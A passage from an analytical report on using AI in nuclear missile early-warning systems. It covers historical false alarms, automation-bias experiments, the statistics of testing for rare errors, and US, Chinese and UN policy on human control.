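| The reliability grade was suspiciously high | Only with a separate check on the program that produced it |
| The United States would not attack like this | Only through intelligence, which could be wrong |

Software would probably handle the radar evidence better than Petrov could. According to Physics Today, the more reliable ground radars showed nothing unusual, but they would have picked up the missiles only minutes later. Soviet radars gave about 15 minutes' warning, compared with up to 30 from the satellites. An empty radar screen was therefore almost no evidence against an attack in the first few minutes, but would have been very strong evidence after 20.

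Petrov's knowledge of the satellite system is harder to replace. He was deputy head of the department that wrote its algorithms and spent most of his time refining its software, according to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018). Few officers will know a neural network that well, especially if a contractor built it. Petrov was also on duty only by chance, because he was covering for a sick colleague.

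Adding intelligence might have made things worse. The Soviet Union was then using RYAN to collect signs of an American first strike. A system that included those reports would have started with a higher estimate of the chance of war, and so rated the satellite alarm as more likely to be real.

On the other hand, software could have accounted for the position of the Sun, which explained the alarm. That calculation takes a fraction of a second, but the system's designers had not thought to include it.

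### How much one success proves

Every warning of a nuclear attack so far has been false. An officer who dismissed them all without examining them would have been right every time, so Petrov's correct judgment can't show how well he could tell a false alarm from a real attack. His case shows that a person can reject a machine's high-confidence warning, but not how often people do.

Less than four weeks earlier, on 1 September 1983, Soviet officers had shot down a Korean airliner after mistaking it for an American reconnaissance plane. They were tracking the American plane on radar when the airliner strayed off course near it, and they lost the first aircraft and picked up the second. A fighter pilot reported that the plane had flashing lights, but they still ordered him to fire. All 269 people on board died. As in Petrov's case, the officers had ambiguous data, little time and a strong fear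 of the United States.

Other officers may also have learned the wrong lesson from how Petrov was treated afterwards. He believed investigators tried to make him a scapegoat for faults in the system. *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (Messmer, 2025) states that Petrov was officially reprimanded for not following protocol. Officers who know that overruling the machine can damage their careers, even when the machine is wrong, have a good reason to accept its assessment.

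### The Norwegian rocket of 1995

In 1983 the satellites reported missiles that did not exist, but on 25 January 1995 a Russian radar detected a real rocket, and the crews had to judge its purpose. Norwegian and American scientists had launched it from the Norwegian island of Andøya to study the northern lights. It was larger than earlier research rockets from the site, and on radar it resembled an American Trident submarine-launched missile. Norway had told Russia about the launch in advance, but the notice apparently never reached the radar crews.

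Russian planners thought an American attack might begin with one missile, exploding at high altitude to blind their radars, so a single rocket was not necessarily reassuring. Petrov's rule that nobody starts a war with only five missiles would have contradicted that scenario.

Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn’t Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020) sets out conflicting accounts of how far the alarm went. President Boris Yeltsin said he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time and followed the rocket's path with his generals. Peter Pry, a former CIA official, called the incident "the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age". Nikolai Sokov, a former Russian diplomat, agrees that the alert reached the briefcase but says it ended within minutes and reportedly never reached the missile crews. Podvig doubts the alert reached Yeltsin that day. He finds it plausible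 that officials staged the briefcase scene the next day, and rates the danger at 3 out of 10.

Podvig's scepticism seems justified. Russia was doing badly in its war in Chechnya, and a Russian newspaper suggested at the time that Yeltsin wanted to remind the West of his nuclear forces. The services that ran the warning system were also trying to stop the missile forces from taking it over, so they benefited from a story about its importance. Yeltsin's part in the alarm remains doubtful, but the crews did raise one, and they resolved it by tracking the rocket until they could see it was heading away from Russia.

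A fused system could have compared the launch with Norway's notice if somebody had entered it. According to one Russian account, the notice gave the location but not the time, because the launch depended on the weather. The software would then have had to allow for a launch at any time over several days. The longer that period, the easier it would be to mistake a real missile from nearby waters for the research rocket.

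### Experiments on machine advice

Automation bias means accepting a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, means rejecting a machine's output when it is better than one's own judgement. Both errors have killed people. In 2003, faulty automated tracking and identification contributed to two accidents in which Patriot air-defence missiles killed a total of three friendly aircrew. In 1988, the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) states that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and that the crew rejected that identification.

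*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; published in a journal in 2024) reports the largest experiment in a military setting. It involved 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each participant had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly. They then saw advice attributed to an AI system or a human analyst, which was right or wrong at random, and they could change their answer.

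Participants changed their answers 23 percent of the time. With AI advice, the estimated rate was 20 percent for people with the least AI knowledge and experience, 25 percent for those with somewhat more, and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. However, they counted all changes, including those from wrong answers to right ones, so the rates measure how much the advice influenced people, not how often it misled them. Participants also averaged only 53 percent in the practice rounds, when guessing would have scored 50, and it is reasonable for someone who is guessing to take advice.

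Kahn and colleagues repeated the test in May 2025 with 236 cadets from West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. For the main comparison, they used only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer for themselves.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
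| Rounds in which they switched to wrong AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of switching when the AI was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Rounds counted as rejecting correct AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The second and third rows differ because the second appears to include the rounds in which the AI was right, about half of the total. By either measure, cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public. The gap remained after adjusting for practice scores, age, sex and AI background.

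The last row is harder to interpret. The cadets had AI advice in 516 easier rounds, and the advice should have been correct in about 258 of them. Kahn and colleagues count 229 rejections, which would mean that cadets rejected nearly 90 percent of correct advice. The count more likely includes rounds in which the cadet had already given the right answer, the AI agreed, and the cadet kept it. If so, the study overstates algorithm aversion and does not support its conclusion that this error was much more common than automation bias.

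The cadets' results may not apply to warning crews. The cadets were students earning a little course credit, with nothing at stake. Their AI was wrong half the time, while good warning software would be right in most routine cases. A 2016 review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people make more automation-bias errors when a system is consistently accurate. The experiment could not test whether people fail to act when a machine gives no alert, which is how automation bias would lead to a missed attack. No published experiment appears to have tested nuclear warning crews.

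### Whether explanations and confidence scores help

Cadets paid attention to how well tested the adviser was. They changed their answers 8.5 percent of the time when the description said it had undergone extensive testing, and 4.6 percent when it was still in training. The comparison group hardly reacted, at 11.7 and 11.4 percent. (The study's summary table gives overall rates about twice as high, so the ratios are safer to use than the levels.)

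Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, and in real life it usually makes sense to trust a tested system more. But in the experiment the "tested" adviser was no more likely to be right. The cadets were responding to a label that carried no information, and officers might respond the same way to a contractor's unsupported claims.

Civilian experiments modestly support the use of numerical confidence scores. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) found that scores helped people recognise when to trust a model but did not by themselves improve the final decisions. Explanations can do harm, since *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) found that they made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

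Making people think before they accept the advice seems to work better. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), for example by asking people to decide for themselves before seeing the AI's answer. These designs reduced overreliance compared with simple explanations, although people liked the most effective ones least. A warning centre could similarly ask officers to record what they conclude from the satellite reports and from the radar reports before it displays the fused score, but this would use up some of the seconds the software had saved.

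Officers also need to know which assumptions a score depends on. In the earlier worked example, allowing for a small shared cause of false alarms cut the chance of a real attack from 96 to 9 percent. Displaying both figures would prompt an officer to ask whether the two reports might share a cause. "96 percent" alone would be precise but possibly very misleading, like the "3" on Petrov's console.

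### Whether AI gives leaders more time

US military leaders often say that AI will give decision-makers more time. Admiral Richard Correll, the head of Strategic Command, has said that AI can flag signs of change long before a human analyst can, leaving more time to warn leaders (GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*). The Chinese analysts whom Richter and Tom cite make a similar case. In *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) agree that well-designed automation could allow more time in a crisis, but warn that an opaque warning system could lead people to defer to it instead of using their own judgement.

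Mishra and Reiner quote Strategic Command's aim to "accelerate human decision-making", which is different from giving a leader longer to decide.

Correll's example concerns intelligence before a launch, where AI might save hours or days. After a launch, it could save much less. Suppose software cut the warning teams' three minutes in Blair's timeline to 30 seconds, and every later step up to the president's briefing came two and a half minutes earlier. The president would have about nine and a half minutes to decide instead of seven. But radar, the second sensor, would not detect the missiles any sooner, so all the extra time would come before it reported. If radar confirmed the attack at minute 15, the president would still have only two minutes left.

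Officers might spend some of the time saved checking the software. Messmer warns that they may have neither the time nor the information to challenge a neural network's wrong answer. If the old procedure took three minutes partly because people were comparing displays and asking questions, cutting those minutes would also remove a safeguard.

Faster weapons or closer launches could also cancel out the time the software saves. An ICBM that flies 10,000 kilometres in 30 minutes covers about 800 kilometres in two and a half minutes, so a submarine that moved roughly that much closer before firing would offset the gain.

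### Where the saved time goes

Conventional war offers some evidence of how armed forces use faster analysis. During the 2026 war with Iran, the US military used an AI-assisted targeting system called Maven. According to Kahn and colleagues, Maven gave commanders information in minutes that used to take hours or days to get, and helped the United States attack thousands of targets in a short period. The military used at least some of the time it saved on each target to attack more of them.

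Agahi cites one strike from that war as a warning about AI-generated assessments. On 28 February 2026, a strike on an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The strike involved conventional targeting, not nuclear warning. No published investigation appears to establish what part, if any, AI-assisted intelligence played in choosing the target, so the strike is not yet evidence of automation bias.

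A president facing a nuclear warning does not have a queue of thousands of targets, so there is less pressure to use the time saved for more attacks. But some military thinkers treat decision speed as a weapon. A paper from the Institute for National Strategic Studies, part of the US National Defense University, proposes recognising "decision-space" as a domain of warfare, in which AI structures human judgement at speed.

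Leaders could also use time gained before a launch for a pre-emptive attack. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* (2026) describes American interest in "left of launch" operations, which use sabotage, cyberattacks or air strikes to stop missiles before launch. It argues that promises to keep a human in the loop have drawn attention away from this danger. A leader with two days' notice of launch preparations could telephone the other government, as General VanHerck hoped, or plan a strike on the launchers. The article makes a good case that the second option deserves more attention, but it does not show that AI has made any government more likely to choose it.

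*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), summarising the debate, notes that sceptics also fear machines could escalate a crisis before people can intervene. That danger is greatest where software can act on its own assessment. Even if the software only gives advice, faster warning can shorten the time a leader has to decide, because it can make launch on warning possible for a country that previously had to ride out an attack.

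China may be the most important example. While its warning was too slow for it to fire before enemy missiles landed, its leaders could take hours or days to decide how to retaliate. If better satellites and faster software make an early warning counterstrike possible and leaders adopt that policy, they will have far less time to decide than before, even though each minute saved in processing gives them longer to think.

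## Testing the system and limiting what it may do

Before a government lets warning software influence decisions about nuclear war, someone has to judge whether it makes few enough mistakes. Testers can measure how often it makes common errors in a few weeks. But the error that matters most, a false report of a mass attack, has to be so rare that no practical test can measure its rate directly.

### Why a clean record proves so little

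Suppose false mass-attack reports come at random, $\lambda$ times a year on average. The chance of seeing none in $n$ years is $e^{-\lambda n}$. The 95 percent upper limit is the rate at which such a clean record would have only a 5 percent chance of happening:

$$e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

To show that a system gives fewer than one false mass-attack report a century, testers would therefore need about 300 years without one.

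| Years without a false mass-attack report | Highest rate consistent with that record |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 a year |
| 1 | 3 a year |
| 10 | 1 in about 3 years |
| 46 | 1 in about 15 years |
| 300 | 1 in 100 years |

About 46 years have passed since the American false alarms of June 1980. Even a perfect record since then would leave the upper limit on the false alarm rate at one in 15 years, and engineers have replaced much of the equipment and software in that time. A single false alarm during a 300-year test would lengthen the test to about 474 years. Even a good system could fail, since one with a true rate of one false alarm in 1,000 years would have a 26 percent chance of at least one in 300 years.

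Running more copies of the software adds little evidence. Ten command centres that process the same satellite data would all react to the same glint of sunlight, so a year at ten centres is closer to one year of evidence than to ten. The formula also assumes a constant rate. A crisis brings jamming, unusual troop movements and more missile launches, and quiet years provide little evidence of how the software would handle them.

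Aircraft engineers have the same difficulty. In 1993, the NASA researchers Ricky Butler and George Finelli argued that testing could not establish the extremely low failure rates required of flight-control software, because the tests would take far too long.

Keeping the satellite and radar verdicts separate reduces the testing needed. Three years without a false mass-attack report from one sensor channel would show, at the same level of confidence, that the channel gives no more than one such report a year. If both channels met that standard and their errors were independent, false reports would coincide about once in 26,000 years, as in the earlier example. Engineers could then replace a 300-year test with a three-year test and an argument that the two channels share no cause of error. They would have to base that argument on the design, because testing it would again take 300 years.

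### Replaying recorded data

Testers can run new software on years of stored sensor data in a few weeks. The recordings contain real clouds, fires and equipment faults, and 15 years of them would include 30 equinoxes, when sunlight can strike at the angle that caused the Soviet satellites' false alarm in 1983. But 15 years of recordings provide only 15 years of evidence, however fast they are replayed. If the software processed them all without a false mass-attack report, the true rate of such reports could still be one every five years.

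The result also means little if the developers trained the software on the same recordings. A separate office should hold back part of the archive and use it only for acceptance tests. Each time developers see their score and revise the software, the held-back recordings become a weaker test of how it handles unfamiliar data, so the office needs a supply of new ones.

Replay is also limited when the software being tested controls the sensors. The archive contains only what the radar detected where the old system pointed it. If the new software would have pointed the radar elsewhere, or lowered its detection threshold after a satellite alert, testers can't tell from the archive what the radar would have detected. Fusion software that directs sensors therefore needs live trials as well.

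### Simulated attacks

Testers have no recordings of a nuclear attack, so they have to simulate attacks to measure how often the system misses one. By the same rule, 300 independent simulated attacks with no misses put the upper limit on the miss rate at about 1 percent. A computer could run 300,000, again with no misses, and lower the limit to 0.001 percent, but that limit would cover only the kinds of attack the simulator can produce, and an enemy might choose a different kind.

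Some precautions make the test harder to pass by luck. Testers can insert simulated missiles into real recordings, so that at least the background is real. One team can build the training simulator and another the test simulator. The scenarios should include attacks that destroy radars, attacks with only a few missiles, and a large space launch during a crisis.

Simulations can also test the officers. Testers could show a crew a confident but wrong assessment, give them only the few minutes they would have in a real alert, and record what they check and report. The experiments with students and cadets could not test officers in this way. The simulations must run on separate computers and use messages that no one could mistake for real ones, because simulated attack data caused the false alarm of November 1979.

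### Running beside the old system

In a shadow trial, the new software receives live data and records its results while crews still rely on the old system. This is the best way to find practical faults, such as late data, mismatched clocks and formats that changed without notice, and it also measures common errors well. With 6,500 tracks a month, the volume that American crews reported, testers could use one month of data to measure the share of false tracks a filter removes to within about one percentage point, if the tracks were independent.

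A year of testing without a false report of a mass attack sets an upper limit of only three such reports a year. The trial is more useful for the cases in which the two systems disagree, because analysts can work out which was right and why. They should also examine a sample of the cases in which the systems agree, or they will miss errors that both make.

A shadow trial works only if the new system has no influence on decisions. If its screen is in the same room, a worried officer may look at it. Because nobody is supposed to act on the system's advice, the trial also gives no evidence about automation bias.

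### Adversarial testing

Testers can also attack the system by jamming sensors, altering training data or breaking into the network. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed one is much weaker evidence that the system is secure, since a foreign intelligence service may have more time and better information than the testers.

Two independent teams can give a rough idea of how much remains undiscovered. If one team finds 12 weaknesses and the other finds 10, and five are on both lists, the total is probably about

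$$\frac{12 \times 10}{5} = 24$$

The teams have found 17 different weaknesses between them, which leaves about seven still to be found. This method assumes that all weaknesses are equally easy to find. In practice both teams tend to find the obvious ones, so their lists overlap more and the estimate comes out too low.

### Retesting after every update

Engineers can often work out which results a change to a line of conventional code will affect. This is harder with a neural network, because retraining adjusts many of its internal numbers at once, so a change that helps it recognise a new missile may also alter its response to sunlit cloud. If developers update the model twice a year, no version builds up more than six months of experience, and the upper limit on the rate of false mass-attack reports never falls below six a year.

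Test results for an old version still largely apply to a new one if the two behave almost identically, but the developers have to show that they do. They can run both on the same recordings and simulations and review every event that the two versions classify differently. The new version can then run beside the old one before replacing it, and the old one can be kept ready to take over again. Frequent updates are hard to avoid because an enemy's new missile may require one. A sensible compromise is to update the parts that only sort or display tracks more often than the parts that can report an attack.

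### What auditors have found

Official findings on missile-warning software are mostly about management, delays and equipment. In 1981, GAO reported that NORAD's computers did not meet the command's needs, partly because the Pentagon had made it use a standard military model. In 2008, GAO examined a fault in the flight software of the Space-Based Infrared System. The Pentagon expected the repair to take 15 months and cost about $414 million, which GAO thought optimistic. The system's first geosynchronous satellite was supposed to launch in late 2009 but did not launch until May 2011.

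Neither report covered machine learning. No public audit or official test appears to show how often machine learning in nuclear warning raises false alarms or misses attacks. The best published figures are still Northrop Grumman's figures for its own product.

A shortage of suitable tests may partly explain the lack of published results. In February 2026, more than 60 specialists from government, industry and research met to discuss AI and nuclear risk. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists' summary of the meeting, concludes that testing is lagging behind the development of new uses. It reports that policymakers often understood too little about current models to write precise rules, and that AI developers knew too little about nuclear operations to predict how their products would behave in them. It suggests a dedicated testing programme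 for nuclear-related AI, covering reliability, deliberate attacks and how well people and software perform together. These conclusions are based on participants' views rather than measurements.

### American policy and law

The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review committed the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Because missile warnings inform those decisions, the commitment also covers the warning system, at least on paper.

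The policy doesn't define what the human has to do. An operator who presses a button twice to release a computer's report counts as being in the loop, and so does an officer who spends three minutes comparing satellite and radar data. The policy would also allow a fused score to replace the two separate reports, as long as a person passed it on.

The future of American policy is also uncertain. The second Trump administration had not published its own nuclear review when Saalman (2026) wrote *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. Saalman thinks the policy may be changing, since the administration's AI plan puts competitiveness ahead of regulation.

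In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, Congress stated a policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, such as the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's nuclear decision. The act does not set a standard for warning software. A 2023 bill, the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act, would have denied federal money to systems that launch nuclear weapons without meaningful human control. It does not appear to have become law, and it also dealt with launching weapons rather than warning.

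### Pledges between governments

On 16 November 2024, the United States and China affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This was a political statement without definitions or inspections. A year later, as Saalman notes, China returned to an older, vaguer phrase in a government paper on arms control, which referred to human control over "relevant weapon systems". China did not withdraw the 2024 statement, but did not repeat it in the paper.

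After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said both sides had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). This covers conventional as well as nuclear operations, so it is broader than the 2024 statement. However, Bessent was describing the agreement in a television interview, and neither government has explained how it will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

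Trump and Xi also met President Putin in Shenzhen. Their joint declaration, published in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), repeats that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". In it, the leaders promise a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but they do not mention AI or warning systems. They set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

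The United Nations has gone further in its wording than these governments have with each other. On 1 December 2025, the General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, its first on AI in nuclear command systems. The resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), demands human control and oversight of entire nuclear command, control and communications systems, not only of the decision to fire. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies that put this into practice. The preamble notes that France and Britain already promise human involvement in actions critical to "informing and executing sovereign decisions", much like the American policy.

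The General Assembly adopted the resolution by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, but such resolutions are not binding. Every nuclear-armed state opposed it or abstained, according to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2026). Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* records that the United States, Russia, Britain and France had voted against it in committee. The text cited British and French policy with approval, so those two countries' votes suggest that they objected more to outside rules than to human control. American diplomats objected on similar grounds to a separate resolution on military AI in general. They said it risked a "global governance regime" with central control over the technology, as quoted in Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

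The 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty produced even less, ending without an agreed document mainly because of a dispute over Iran. An early draft had mentioned entanglement, interference in command and control, and human control over nuclear weapons. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* reports that the fourth and last revision dropped all of these references but kept a call to discuss the risks and benefits of new technologies. Agreement on Iran would therefore not have produced a commitment on AI. InDepthNews reports that only Russia had opposed the AI passage in earlier drafts. The next review conference is due in 2031.

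States without nuclear weapons have continued to call for human control of these weapons. The 75 parties to the treaty that bans them did so in early December 2026, citing the risks of AI, Periódico Zócalo's *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares* reported. The nuclear powers did not attend the meeting.

| Commitment | Status in December 2026 | Coverage of warning |
|---|---|---|
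| US policy of 2022 | In the last published review; future uncertain | Yes, through "informing" |
| US defence act for 2025 | Law, as a statement of policy | Not directly |
| British and French policy | National policy | Yes, through "informing" |
| US-China statement of 2024 | Political pledge | No |
| Trump-Xi agreement of 2026 | Described by a US official; details unpublished | No |
| UN resolution 80/23 | Adopted, not binding | Yes, as part of command systems |
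| Non-Proliferation Treaty review | No agreed document | None |

A government could keep the US-China promise of human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons and still start a nuclear war because of faulty software. If a program reported an attack that was not happening, and a president believed it and ordered retaliation, a human would still have made the decision. Robin Geiss, who heads the UN's disarmament research institute, described a similar problem in ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026). Geiss said that because AI is spreading into early warning and reconnaissance, it is "quite difficult to say at which point we're actually really losing control".

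### Proposals to restrict the software

Governments could ban machine learning from launch warning. The rule would be clear, and they would not have to prove something that no test can prove. But SciTec already advertises machine learning in the software that processes American infrared data, so a ban would mean removing tools that crews use. It might also leave crews with more false tracks and cause them to miss fainter missiles. Nor would a ban rule out software errors, since conventional software contributed to false alarms in 1979 and 1980.

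A narrower ban looks more practical. It would let machine learning help to detect and track objects, but leave people and conventional software to judge whether a launch was an attack. That judgement would still depend on the tracks. If a learned filter removes half of the tracks from a real attack, officers will assess only the half that remains. The Federation of American Scientists' summary recommends starting with lower-risk uses, such as maintenance, and guarding against "function creep", the gradual extension of a tool to more sensitive jobs.

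Letting AI advise but not trigger anything is the easiest limit to adopt, because most governments already say they intend this. It would prevent software from raising an alert level by itself. It would be less of a safeguard for the president's decision, because the president has only a few minutes and may have no other assessment to compare with the machine's. The rule also needs to define advice, since a program that selects which tracks an officer sees has a large influence even if it never recommends anything.

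Requiring separate satellite and radar verdicts would address that problem more directly and make the system easier to test. But engineers would have to build and maintain two chains of software, and the rule would have the known weaknesses of dual phenomenology when a sensor fails or the weapon is a cruise missile. The requirement would fit poorly in a treaty because foreign governments could not check compliance without access to secret software. It could still work as a national rule, since a government has its own reasons to want an independent check.

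### Launch notifications and shared data

Fewer unexpected launches would give any system fewer chances to make a mistake. A 1988 agreement requires the United States and Russia to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range ballistic missile launches. The United States and China have no equivalent agreement. Many other countries have joined the Hague Code of Conduct, a voluntary commitment to announce launches in advance.

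China's test of a submarine-launched missile on 6 July 2026 showed how weak the arrangements for launch notification are in the Pacific. American officials complained that China had given only a few hours' notice and too little detail, according to AsiaOne's *US criticises China for short notice ahead of missile test* (2026). A State Department official later said China had given "two hours' notice at best" and some affected countries none, as *US Criticizes China Over Nuclear Missile Test in Pacific Ocean* (2026) reported. Forty-one countries, including the United States, signed a statement promising advance notice of their own launches. In China Military's *China rejects US 'political manipulation' over missile test notification* (2026), China's disarmament ambassador called the notice a goodwill gesture and the American criticism a double standard.

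How a launch notice reaches warning software may matter more than how early it arrives. Two hours' notice would be ample if it went straight into the system in a standard format, with the launch area, time window and expected landing zone. In 1995, Norway's notice reached Russia well before the launch but did not help the radar crews. An attacker could also announce a test as cover for a real strike, so software should treat a launch as explained only if the number of missiles and their path match the notice, and it should keep tracking them even if they do.

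Governments could go further and share what their sensors detect. Russian and American officers sat together in Colorado over the New Year of 2000, in case computer date errors caused a false alarm. In June 2000, the two countries agreed to set up a permanent centre in Moscow for exchanging launch data, but it never opened, partly because of disputes over tax and liability. But shared data can reveal what a country's sensors miss, and in a crisis, officers might suspect that the other side was feeding them false reports.

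Countries need less trust to talk by telephone than to share a data feed. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). It is unclear whether the channel would cover a false missile warning, or whether anyone could use it within the few minutes available.

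### Ending launch on warning

All these proposals are meant to prevent false alarms or help officers recognise them. Ending launch on warning would instead make a false alarm less dangerous. Suppose a system gave a false mass-attack report once in 50 years and leaders had a 1 in 20 chance of firing because of it. A mistaken launch would then happen about once in 1,000 years. Nobody could prove by testing that new software had made false reports rarer, but a change of policy could greatly reduce the chance that leaders would fire because of one.

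The United States could still retaliate after riding out an attack, because missile submarines at sea would probably survive. Supporters of launch on warning object that an enemy might be more tempted to strike if it expected to destroy the American silos. They also worry that a president's orders might not reach the submarines. Better protection for leaders and communications would answer part of their objection, but it would be expensive and might not work.

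Another government would have little reason to rely on a promise to wait, because it could not inspect the policy and a president could reverse it in minutes. A country could still benefit from adopting the policy alone, since waiting protects it against its own false alarms whether or not others believe the promise. China could once only ride out an attack. Its equivalent step would be to use its new warning system to protect leaders and disperse forces, but not to launch weapons before impact.

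### Questions for an evaluator

- Does the software detect missiles, track them, or judge whether a launch is an attack? What can it trigger without a person?
- How many years of data and how many simulated attacks support the claimed error rates, and what are the 95 percent upper limits?
- Who chose the test data, and had the developers seen it before?
- Can officers see what the satellites and radars each reported before any fusion? Which computers, suppliers and training data do the two chains share?
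- What does the software display when a sensor stops working or the data look unlike anything in its training?
- How often did crews catch its mistakes in realistic exercises, with no more time than they would have in an attack?
- Which verdicts changed after the last update, and who reviewed them?
- How quickly can crews go back to the previous system?
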